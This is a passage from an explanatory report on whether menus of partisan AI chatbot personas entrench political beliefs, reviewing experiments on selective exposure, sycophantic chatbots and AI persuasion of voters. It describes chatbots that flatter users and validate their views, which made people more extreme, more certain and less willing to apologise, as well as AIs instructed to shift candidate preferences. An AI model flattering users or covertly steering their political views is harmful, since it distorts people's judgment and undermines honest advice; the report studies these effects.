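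Laboratory studies record real choices, but in an artificial setting. Participants see the options side by side, with their political leanings visible, and often have to pick one. This makes a preference easy to detect but probably exaggerates how much it matters in ordinary life, where people also choose sources out of habit or because a friend sent a link.

Browsing records capture those other influences and tend to show much less separation. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2011), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, calculated that the average conservative visited news sites whose audiences were about 61% conservative, compared with about 53% for the sites the average liberal visited. Most people got their news from large sites that both sides visited, and few spent much time on partisan ones. These records may understate selectivity, because two people can visit the same site and read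 different articles.

Whether laboratory studies or studies of ordinary browsing apply better to a menu depends on its layout. Choosing a persona in advance resembles a laboratory choice, because the user has to decide among named options. An optional invitation under a neutral answer is closer to ordinary browsing, since many users will never tap it.

### A menu of two chatbots

The experiment closest to a viewpoint menu comes from He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information…*. They built a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot, both using GPT-5.1. Each bot searched news sites that shared its leaning and had instructions to reflect that ideology. Each response began with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable and cited at least three sources, including professional fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible.

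In one study, 412 US adults used both bots. They rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed four with each bot, and rated their trust again. In the other study, 293 adults chose a single bot and used it for all eight headlines. The choice screen listed news outlets that each bot would use, such as *The Guardian*, MSNBC and *Mother Jones* for one, and Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax for the other. It didn't call either bot liberal or conservative.

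| Participants | Chose the left-leaning bot | Chose the right-leaning bot |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| Moderates | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Conservatives | 35.8% | 64.2% |

If the study had included equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, about 77% of participants would have chosen the like-minded bot. That is a ratio of more than three to one, compared with roughly two to one in the older research.

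Three in four moderates chose the left-leaning bot, which suggests that its list of outlets had some appeal apart from politics. Some participants may just have thought *The Guardian* a better place to check a fact than Breitbart. This may be partly why liberals look more selective than conservatives. Compared with moderates, liberals were 13 points more likely to choose the left-leaning bot and conservatives were 40 points less likely, which suggests that politics influenced conservatives more. The comparison is rough, though, because people who call themselves moderate may lean left on average.

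More than a third of conservatives chose the opposing bot, as supporters of menus hope people will. It's hard to know why, because the menu had no neutral option, and a conservative who wanted an impartial fact-checker had to choose between two partisan ones. It's also unclear why others chose the like-minded bot. They may have been seeking agreement, avoiding disagreement, or looking for sources they considered accurate. Participants chose only once and couldn't switch, as if they had picked a persona in advance.

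Fact-checks from bots with opposing politics worked almost as well as those from like-minded bots. When a bot correctly called a headline true, trust in that headline rose by an average of 0.93 points among people who used both bots and 1.09 points among people who had chosen one. When a bot correctly called a headline false, trust fell by 0.78 points in the first group and 0.85 in the second.

The main exception was true headlines that were far from the user's own politics. He and colleagues placed users, bots and headlines on a seven-point political scale. Their estimates from the study with both bots imply that, for a true headline four points from the user, trust rose about 0.1 points less for each extra point of distance between the user and the bot. This effect disappeared for true headlines closer to the user, and false headlines showed no such pattern.

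A conservative who picked the right-leaning bot could therefore still learn that a story flattering to conservatives was false. People who had chosen their bot lost less trust in a false headline when it was close to their own politics, but they generally accepted the correction. The bots' design probably helped, since both consulted professional fact-checkers where possible and so usually reached the same verdict. On a question such as whether to restrict gender-affirming care, no fact-checker's verdict would lead two personas to the same answer.

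Users who chose the right-leaning bot got slightly less accurate answers. It correctly identified 80–86% of true headlines, compared with 88–91% for the left-leaning bot. Users were poor at spotting the mistakes. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in it fell by about one point, more than when it correctly identified a false one.

Letting people choose their bot may also have kept liberals and conservatives further apart. Before using the bots, both groups had similar trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. After correct fact-checks, conservatives trusted these headlines less than liberals did, but only in the study where people chose their bot. The difference was small and the two studies had different participants, so it could easily be due to chance.

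### Choosing between ordinary chatbots

Most people choose a chatbot by brand rather than from a list of political outlooks, and their reasons may have nothing to do with politics. *Political Identity Drives Choice of Large Language Models* (Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether politics still affects that choice. According to *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026), 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and later chose a system for a task that paid them for accuracy. Some participants saw the real brand names and others neutral labels. The researchers also varied whether political or general-knowledge answers came first.

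Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 points in a later task that paid people for accuracy. Payment may not explain the increase, because people had also seen more of the systems by then, but it didn't remove the gap. Paying people for accuracy gives them no reason to switch if they believe the system their side favours is more accurate.

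These gaps are much smaller than the 53-point gap for the two fact-checking bots, where 89% of liberals and 36% of conservatives chose the left-leaning one. This may be partly because general-purpose chatbots differ less in their politics, and offering four options instead of two also affects the size of the gaps. Still, the comparison suggests that people choose more along political lines when the political difference is obvious, as it would be on a viewpoint menu.

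People also tended to return to systems they had previously preferred. In Heseltine and colleagues' experiment, 71% did so, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random among the four systems. Törnberg and colleagues' calculations imply a rate of about 65% with neutral labels and 77% with brand names, so most of this loyalty didn't depend on the brand. Returning may be sensible, since a system that gave good answers once will probably do so again. But if people treat personas the same way, the first one a user picks could shape what they read for months. This loyalty could also shape the systems if companies train each one on feedback from its own users.

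Similar sorting has appeared outside the laboratory. On the social network X, users can ask Grok or Perplexity, an AI search company's chatbot, to check a post by mentioning the bot in a reply. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied all 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to the two bots between February and September 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republican than Democratic, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. The choice could matter because when both bots rated the same post, one called it true and the other false 13.6% of the time.

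People could use both bots on the same site, so ease of access doesn't fully explain the split. But party differences can reflect other differences between people. *The Politics of AI* used Gallup surveys to compare how often Democrats and Republicans use AI at work. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans reported frequent use. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for education, and it reversed when they also accounted for occupation and industry. Grok's and Perplexity's users may likewise differ in ways that have little to do with wanting an AI that shares their politics.

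### Writing a question and picking a side

Users can seek agreement through what they ask a chatbot as well as through which chatbot they choose. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* covers three online studies of political conversations with ChatGPT. In the first, two groups of 508 and 533 people wrote prompts. The researchers found only limited signs that people sought agreement and none that they avoided disagreement. In another, 495 people chose from a preview of arguments on both sides and picked more that supported their views than challenged them.

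This contrast weakens the case for menus, because a menu could create selective exposure that an open question would not. Someone who types "Should the law restrict gender-affirming care for minors?" hasn't picked a side, and a reasonably balanced chatbot will cover both. If she must first choose between buttons marked "conservative" and "progressive", she has to pick a side before reading anything. The two studies measured different things, so this effect is a conjecture, but it is another reason to show users a neutral answer before offering them personas.

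In the remaining study, 970 people read a ChatGPT answer that supported their view, challenged it or balanced both sides. They found challenging answers the least credible and were more likely to seek supporting information after reading one. This fits Hart and colleagues' finding that people feel less need for agreement when they have already received some.

A progressive who opens a conservative persona on a menu might then switch immediately to the progressive one for a rebuttal. Counting only her last choice would make this look like selective exposure, even though she had just read a strong case against her view.

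In these conversations, people with more intellectual humility, who more readily accept that their beliefs might be wrong, were more open to information on both sides. The need for cognitive closure, a dislike of uncertainty and open questions, was not consistently related to selective exposure.

### How people rate balanced answers

People seem much less partisan when they judge answers they have already read. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics, and collected 180,126 assessments. Participants didn't know which model had written each answer, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

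Hall reported in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats and Republicans each gave answers slanted toward their own party higher marks for quality than members of the other party did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest marks to answers judged unslanted. Hall concluded that Americans on the whole don't want a sycophantic AI that echoes their politics.

The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. The models then expressed more ambivalence, and readers saw their answers as more neutral. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models in future, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025).

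Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested more directly how much people value agreement. They chose 20 issues that divide Americans and found ten questions or comments about each on Reddit, ranging from neutral to highly charged. For each of these 200 prompts, they had GPT-5.4 write one answer for each side and one balanced answer. The balanced answer gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence about reasonable disagreement. They also collected answers from five models that were given no special instructions. Then 7,434 people gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it or what instructions the model had received.

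The researchers converted approval to a scale from 0 to 1, on which each step between "disagree" and "agree" is worth 0.25.

| Answer written by GPT-5.4 | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| For the reader's own side | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| For the opposing side | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Unlike Hall's results, these show that people like agreement best, but only slightly more than balance. Approval was 0.06 points lower for balanced answers than for like-minded ones, about a quarter of a step. It fell another 0.21 points for opposing answers, more than three times as much. In Garrett's terms, this looks more like a dislike of disagreement than a strong desire for agreement, although a reader can disapprove of an answer and still want to know what it contains.

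Some groups reacted more strongly than the averages suggest. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the like-minded one. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Some readers objected to hearing the other side at all. One wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". These reactions fit Hart and colleagues' finding that people become more selective when a subject touches their values. They might also be most tempted to use a viewpoint menu on those subjects.

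The appeal of a menu also depends on how balanced the default answer is. The uninstructed GPT answers scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.60 with conservatives. By this measure, conservatives have more reason to switch from GPT's default to a like-minded persona, because they would gain 0.14 points of approval while liberals would gain 0.03. This may help explain why so many of the companies advertising an AI's politics sell to conservatives.

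### Why ratings and choices conflict

One reason for the conflict is that readers may call an answer unslanted because they agree with it. In a hypothetical experiment with only two answers, one conservative and one progressive, every reader rates the answer they agree with at 8 out of 10 and calls it unslanted. They rate the other at 4 and call it slanted. If the researchers group the ratings by whether the reader called the answer slanted, conservatives and progressives will both appear to prefer unslanted answers by 8 to 4, even though neither answer is neutral.

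Something like this probably contributes to Hall's result, which also depends on how readers perceived the answers. Republicans saw more of a leftward slant than Democrats did in every major model Hall compared. Stray and colleagues provide stronger evidence. When asked whether an answer was fair, readers scored the one-sided answer for their own side at least as highly as the balanced one, with an average difference of no more than 2%.

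But this can't be the whole explanation. In the thought experiment, nobody notices a slant in their own favour, but Democrats in Hall's study saw a leftward slant in three of the five major models he compared. Hall's readers also gave lower marks to answers rated as slanted toward their own party than to those rated as unslanted. Readers seem to dislike obvious partisanship even when it favours them, but to miss milder slants. A persona that openly argues for one side may therefore be less popular than a supposedly neutral chatbot that leans slightly toward the user.

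We also can't infer from a small gap in average ratings how many people would choose each answer. Suppose everyone likes the like-minded answer a quarter of a step more than the balanced one. If they had to choose, they would all choose the like-minded answer. If instead a quarter of people like it a full step more and the rest are indifferent, the average difference is the same, but only that quarter has a reason to choose it.

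In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall also acknowledges that people may think, on reflection, that a neutral answer is better, but in the moment still prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Experiments on demand for sycophantic models are relevant here. A menu of AI personas would record what people choose in the moment, even when it differs from their considered view.

Finally, people often choose a chatbot by its reputation, whereas people who rate answers have read them. When Hall's participants didn't know which model had written each answer, they judged Grok's the most left-leaning of the major models he had compared by late summer 2025. Yet during roughly the same period, the people asking Grok to check posts on X were disproportionately Republican. The bot on X may have answered differently from the version Hall tested, since Renault and colleagues found that versions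 accessed through Grok's developer interface agreed with human fact-checkers more often than the bot did. Even so, many users were probably responding to Grok's owner, Elon Musk, and to its reputation as an alternative to "woke" AI, much as readers once responded to the Fox logo. A persona's name may likewise attract or repel users before they have read any of its answers.

The results are easier to reconcile when we consider whether people could choose a neutral answer. People who must choose between two sides mostly choose their own, but many would probably be content with a balanced answer if offered one, especially on issues that matter less to them.

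This makes the figures from the two-bot experiment a poor guide to a menu that follows a neutral answer. Suppose one user in five (an invented figure) opens such a menu and 77% of them pick a like-minded persona. Only about 15% of all users would then get an answer from a like-minded persona, and about 5% from an opposing one. People who open the menu might well be more partisan than average, which would make the share who pick an opposing persona even smaller.

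It also matters whether users stop after one persona. In the two-bot experiment, people couldn't try the other bot, so the experiment couldn't detect Garrett's pattern of seeking agreement without avoiding disagreement. A company with a working menu could look for this pattern in its records by counting how many users who open a like-minded persona then open an opposing one about the same question.

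## What hearing agreement does to beliefs

The argument that menus entrench beliefs assumes that hearing agreement makes people more extreme, more certain or less open to the other side. Researchers have tested this assumption with chatbots several times, and their results look contradictory partly because they made different comparisons.

Suppose Rosa rates her support for restricting gender-affirming care at 7 out of 10. She would still say 7 after talking to a chatbot that agrees with her, but 5 after talking to one that criticises her view. An experiment comparing the two chatbots would find a two-point difference, even though agreement had no effect on her. To isolate the effect of agreement, researchers would have to compare the agreeable chatbot with no chatbot, or with a chat about something else.

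### Ordinary chatbots

The broadest test is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions, drawn at random from 30 that economists and other social scientists often study. Some had a right answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on the person's values, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, or whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

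Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. Every participant made some decisions without help, some after chatting with an ordinary chatbot designed to behave like ChatGPT, and some after chatting with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Chats lasted up to four minutes and began with a ready-made message, which participants could edit, stating which way they leaned.

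The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic in the narrow sense that it favoured whatever leaning the user had stated. In all 30 tasks, it agreed with users more than it disagreed and flattered them more than it criticised them. Yet it brought users with opposite leanings closer together.

| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
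| Gap between people with opposite leanings, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth, and both groups moved by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the change was at least marginally significant in ten of these. It widened by a marginally significant amount in only one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks, chance could easily produce one such result.

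The estimate of 0.22 is probably a little too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and someone who already plans to pick the option they favour can't move any further toward it, so a chat can only move them away from it. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with a measure of how sure people were, the estimate fell to 0.13, still in the same direction.

The chatbot also made people more confident in their final choices, even when there was no right answer. On average, those choices had moved toward the other side's, so the added confidence does not show entrenchment. The two groups did not move further apart in how sure they were that the best choice lay on the side they had first favoured. On tasks with a right answer, people's choices also became slightly more accurate.

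Few of these decisions are likely to cause disagreement. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied subjects that are more likely to, in three experiments with 3,285 people. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans in the first experiment had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control: one with the uninstructed model, one with a version told to validate their views, and one with a version told to question them. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats.

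Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the researchers expected the uninstructed model to make people's views on gun control more extreme, but it had no significant effect. In the economists' tasks, too, an ordinary chatbot did not push people further in the direction they already leaned.

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), an older study, gives more reason for concern. It compared web search with a chatbot built on a 2023 version of GPT-4. In the study, 115 Americans researched universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities or student debt relief, and then wrote a short essay. The chatbot and the search engine drew on the same 47 documents, which were roughly balanced between the two sides.

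People's attitudes barely changed with either tool, and their essays were equally one-sided. But among chatbot users, questions that favoured their own view outnumbered questions against it by 15–16% of the total, compared with 1.5% among web search users. At three or four questions each, chatbot users asked about half a question more for their view than against it.

The researchers then showed everyone two new articles, one for each side. On a five-point scale, people who had used web search agreed with the article on their own side 0.8 points more than with the opposing one. Among chatbot users, the difference was 1.8 or 1.9 points, depending on whether the chatbot had cited its sources. This suggests people can become less open to the other side without changing their position, which would count as entrenchment. But fewer than 40 people used each version of the chatbot, so the result needs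 repeating on current models.

### Chatbots told to agree

A persona has instructions to take a side, so experiments with deliberately agreeable chatbots are more relevant to menus.

Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot cancelled most of the convergence that the ordinary one had produced, leaving people about as far apart as they would have been with no chat. Agreement has some effect in the direction critics fear, but in this experiment it did not push people apart beyond that level.

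Rathje and colleagues found that a chatbot that validated people's political views made them more extreme and more certain. Iyer reports that extremity rose by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The rise in extremity is roughly the difference between supporting gun control at 80 and at 83 on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, but it followed a brief conversation. A second experiment, using GPT-5, extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal health care. This is the best evidence that agreement hardens political views, because the control group's chat was unrelated to politics.

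The largest effects come from research on personal quarrels, but it used a different comparison. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone in a dispute whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a single reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

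People who were endorsed felt more in the right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.0 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. In messages participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those endorsed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those criticised.

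As in Rosa's case, we can't tell how much of this comes from the endorsement and how much from the criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, explaining that readers often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Their results are useful for someone choosing between a like-minded persona and an opposing one, who will hear either support or criticism. They are much less useful for judging whether opening a like-minded persona is worse than opening none.

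Ordinary chatbots may also be more agreeable about personal quarrels than about politics. Across 11 models, chatbots sided with the person in 51% of the Reddit cases where users had agreed the person was at fault. The agreeable chatbot in the live experiment endorsed people about as often as leading commercial systems do. In Rathje and colleagues' experiment on gun control, by contrast, people's views hardened only when they talked to a specially instructed chatbot.

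### Why users adjusted

Conlon and Schwardmann described their tasks to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked what the ordinary chatbot would do. Most correctly predicted that it would be sycophantic. But 82% thought it would push people further apart, and only 10% expected it to bring them together by as much as it did. The question about sycophancy came first, which may have made respondents more pessimistic.

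Nearly three-quarters of the experts who predicted convergence also expected more sycophancy to bring people closer together. That would happen if blatant flattery made users suspicious and led them to reconsider. In the experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot instead produced less convergence. Only 2.4% of the experts predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would bring people together and that more sycophancy would weaken the effect.

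The researchers' explanation is that the chatbot gave people useful information and that people allowed for its slant. Opposite-leaning users converged more when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments or stated more objective facts. On tasks with a right answer, they also converged more when it mentioned a number close to that answer. Convergence did not increase with longer chats or with more questions from the chatbot, so extra time to think is probably not the reason.

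Information alone doesn't quite explain the result. Supporting and opposing arguments seemed to carry about equal weight, and the chatbot gave more supporting ones. If people had simply counted them, they would have moved further in the direction they already leaned. They may instead have expected a chatbot to be supportive, and taken weaker support than they expected as a reason to doubt their view.

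This explanation fits the pair's model of a tilted adviser, in which the tilt drives people apart only if they badly underestimate it. It also fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, since weekly users had more chance to learn how agreeable chatbots are. But weekly users also found the conversations more useful, and may have paid closer attention. The researchers present the explanation as one possibility, and the evidence for it is mostly correlational.

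Other experiments suggest that people often fail to notice a slant in their favour, so they have no reason to correct for it. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Some participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called the agreeable chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who thought their adviser more objective were also more affected by its endorsement.

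A persona's label could help here. Cheng and colleagues tested a related kind of label by telling some readers that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Readers trusted the AI less, but its endorsement affected them just as much. That is a little discouraging, but it isn't a direct test of persona labels, because a conservative can tell from the label "conservative persona" that the reply will take their side and can't tell that from an AI label.

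### Whether users want more agreement

If people always preferred the more agreeable chatbot, companies would have a reason to keep making them more agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants to rate each conversation and say whether they wanted the same chatbot again. For 1% of participants, the answer determined which chatbot they got later, so participants had some reason to answer honestly.

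Participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. These differences are tiny, but they suggest that people had little desire for more agreement than an ordinary chatbot already offered.

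In the other experiments, people clearly preferred agreeable chatbots. But Rathje and colleagues compared these with chatbots that challenged the user, and Cheng and colleagues with chatbots that disapproved of what the user had done. The results are compatible if people dislike criticism but a little praise is enough for them. Stray and colleagues found the same pattern in ratings of political answers.

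Companies don't seem to be making their chatbots more agreeable over time. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including models behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none matched the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot. Sycophancy has shown no clear upward trend since 2024. A like-minded persona would be an exception, because its developer would have made it one-sided on purpose.

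### Months of agreement

These conversations were all short, but someone might use the same persona for months. The best evidence on longer exposure comes from social media. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues ran an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users around the 2020 US presidential election (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). For three months, they reduced content from like-minded sources in some users' feeds by about a third, and compared these users with others whose feeds they didn't change.

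The people with altered feeds saw more content from sources on the other side and less content with uncivil language. But their attitudes did not measurably change on any of eight outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance. These included how extreme their politics were, how they felt about the other party, and whether they believed false claims.

This is reassuring about a few months of like-minded content, but it doesn't show that agreement is harmless. The researchers reduced like-minded content for three months among people who had probably been seeing it for years, and views formed over years might not soften that quickly. Participants also still saw plenty of like-minded content. Politics made up only a small part of what they saw on Facebook, whereas a persona answers the exact political question a user has just asked.

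*The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, from United Nations University, describes a theoretical model by Chandra and colleagues that suggests why an AI repeatedly agreeing with one person might be more dangerous. A user suggests an idea and the AI affirms it. The user becomes more confident and returns with a bolder version, which the AI affirms too. In the model, this can happen even to someone who weighs evidence perfectly rationally.

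Such a spiral had little chance to develop in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, because participants moved to a new subject after each conversation. The convergence did not fade over the ten tasks, but this shows only that people didn't become more susceptible as they got used to the chatbots. No experiment described here tested what happens when someone returns to the same belief every evening for a month, and the model can't predict how often a spiral would follow.

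There are signs that what people write has changed. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, examined millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, enough to move a typical author into the most extreme 30% of their own side. Yet comments also became less hostile. Comments that appeared to be AI-assisted were more likely to echo the post they answered.

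This is weak evidence about beliefs. Someone who asks ChatGPT to draft a reply may post a more partisan comment than they would have written themselves, without changing their mind. The study also compares two periods instead of randomly giving some people access to AI. The researchers concluded that the 2022 midterm elections and wider trends on Reddit were unlikely to explain the shift.

### Why the results differ

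Differences in subject matter might explain why Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot failed to drive people apart while Rathje and colleagues' validating one made them more extreme. People's views on abortion or guns are often part of their identity, whereas few people identify with their estimate of a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that agreement could have stronger effects on subjects like abortion and guns. They found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but decisions about giving money to a stranger are a poor proxy for views on abortion. Subject matter can't be the whole explanation, though, because the uninstructed chatbot did not harden views on gun control.

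The facts a chatbot includes or leaves out probably affect beliefs more than its validation does. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, with 1,183 people and three different models, separated the two. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the user's view, while others only validated or challenged the user. Agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme views than disagreeable ones did, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

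Using a different method, Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of supporting arguments was a better predictor of how far people converged than the chatbot's agreement or flattery, with flattery the weakest predictor. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic replies about personal quarrels were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

Even a sycophantic chatbot can therefore bring people closer together if it still tells them things that count against their view. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot did this with 38% of its arguments. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied a task in which people learn very little from confirmation. They recruited 557 people for a version of a psychology puzzle about finding a hidden rule. Suppose you see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guess "even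 numbers going up by two", when the rule is "any rising numbers". A chatbot that offers 8, 10, 12 makes you more sure of your guess, but only an example such as 1, 2, 3 could reveal your mistake. In the experiment, an ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth.

Conlon and Schwardmann's two chatbots allow a rough estimate of how one-sided an adviser would have to be to drive people apart. Raising the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77% removed about 0.18 standard deviations of convergence. If each additional percentage point had the same effect, the convergence would disappear at about 80%, and a chatbot that gave only supporting arguments would push the two groups about 0.24 standard deviations further apart. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the data and assumes that users don't expect the extra slant. But it suggests that a persona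 that never mentions the other side could drive people apart, which neither chatbot in the experiment did.

Differences in what researchers measured explain less of the conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between groups and Rathje and colleagues measured extremity, but the two usually rise together. The choice of measure matters more in Sharma and colleagues' study, where people's positions did not change but their reactions to new articles differed.

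### What is closest to a chosen persona

The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment resembles silent personalization more than a persona, because nobody told users about its tilt. Silent personalization is the alternative to a menu that Hall fears, but this chatbot brought people closer together, at least on mostly nonpolitical subjects.

Rathje and colleagues' agreeable chatbot that supplied facts comes closest to what a like-minded persona would say, because it gave a one-sided factual case on a political subject. But it had instructions to validate the user's view, whereas a persona argues for a fixed outlook. The researchers also assigned it to users, without a label to warn them. People who pick a persona themselves may be more receptive to it, or may already hold such firm views that it has little left to change.

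In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave 213 people a search chatbot that shared their view, opposed it or stayed neutral. The like-minded chatbot made people's questions even more one-sided. A persona could do the same. Rosa's conservative persona could shape what she asked next as well as what she read, and a one-sided question would make it easier for the persona to give her another one-sided answer.

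How much a like-minded persona hardens its user's beliefs therefore probably depends more on whether it reports evidence against its own side than on its warmth. As in Egorov and Sonin's model, a label can't supply the evidence the persona leaves out. A developer could test this fairly cheaply by giving one group a persona that argues only its own case, a second group the same persona with instructions to include the strongest contrary facts, and a third group no political chat.

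## What hearing an opposing AI does to beliefs

If Rosa opens the progressive persona, she might shift toward its view, learn its reasons without shifting, or become more confident in her original view. Researchers call the last outcome backfire. Nobody has tested for it with a viewpoint menu, but several teams have assigned people to talk to an AI that argued for one side, regardless of their own views.

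In an early test of whether an opposing AI can change beliefs, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought conspiracy believers were more or less closed to evidence.

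### Arguing about candidates and policies

Political preferences might be harder to shift than a belief about a particular event. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between two leading candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to an AI randomly assigned to support one of them, and then rated the candidates again. In the Canadian and Polish experiments, some of the AIs were instructed to avoid facts and evidence.

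| Election | Participants | Difference between people who heard opposite AIs | The same difference when the AIs avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | – |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

These differences combine the effects of both AIs, so a single AI moved Americans by only about a point and a half on average. But views of presidential candidates are unusually hard to change, because most voters have known for months whom they prefer. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

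The AIs mostly changed the preferences of people who had opposed their candidate. Supporters' preferences had less room to change, but in the American experiment, Harris supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.4 points higher after talking to the pro-Harris AI, and Trump supporters rated theirs 2.6 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump AI. A like-minded persona might therefore affect whether users act on their views more than it affects the views themselves.

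A smaller experiment in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, gives a cleaner estimate because it had a control group. People with strong views on the measure moved toward the position of an AI that argued against them. Among 99 strong opponents, those who heard an AI argue for the measure ended up 14.8 points more supportive than the control group, though with so few people the true effect could easily be as low as 6 points or as high as 24. Among 209 strong supporters, hearing an AI argue against the measure lowered support by 5.6 points.

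The experiments also measured how warmly people felt toward each side. In the US, which AI people heard made no difference to their feelings about either party. In Canada, people who had heard the Conservative leader's AI felt 3.9 points warmer toward Conservatives than people who had heard the Liberal leader's, and the two groups' feelings toward Liberals differed by 2.2 points. In Poland, people felt 4 to 5 points warmer toward a candidate's voters if they had talked to that candidate's AI. So an AI can argue for the other side without making people resent that side, and sometimes it makes them like that side a little more.

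*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials. British adults held more than 91,000 conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations typically lasted nine minutes and moved people an average of 9.4 percentage points toward the AI's position. People who had disagreed with that position at the start moved 15.2 points. A 15-point shift would take Rosa from 7 out of 10 to about 5.5.

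A menu user might read the opposing persona's answer once and close it rather than spend nine minutes arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues tested something similar by giving some people a 200-word persuasive message instead of a conversation. Their figures imply that the message moved people about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation with the same model. The message alone therefore had most of the effect of a conversation, though participants in a paid study probably read more carefully than someone who taps a button out of curiosity.

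All these AIs had instructions to persuade. A persona's instructions would be milder, perhaps only to answer as a progressive would. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest test, in which 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Most participants discussed a proposal with a model for three minutes before saying whether they supported it. Some models had a gentle instruction to argue one side. Others had no political instruction, but the researchers had picked them because their answers to survey questions on that subject leaned left or right. Another model had instructions to present both sides.

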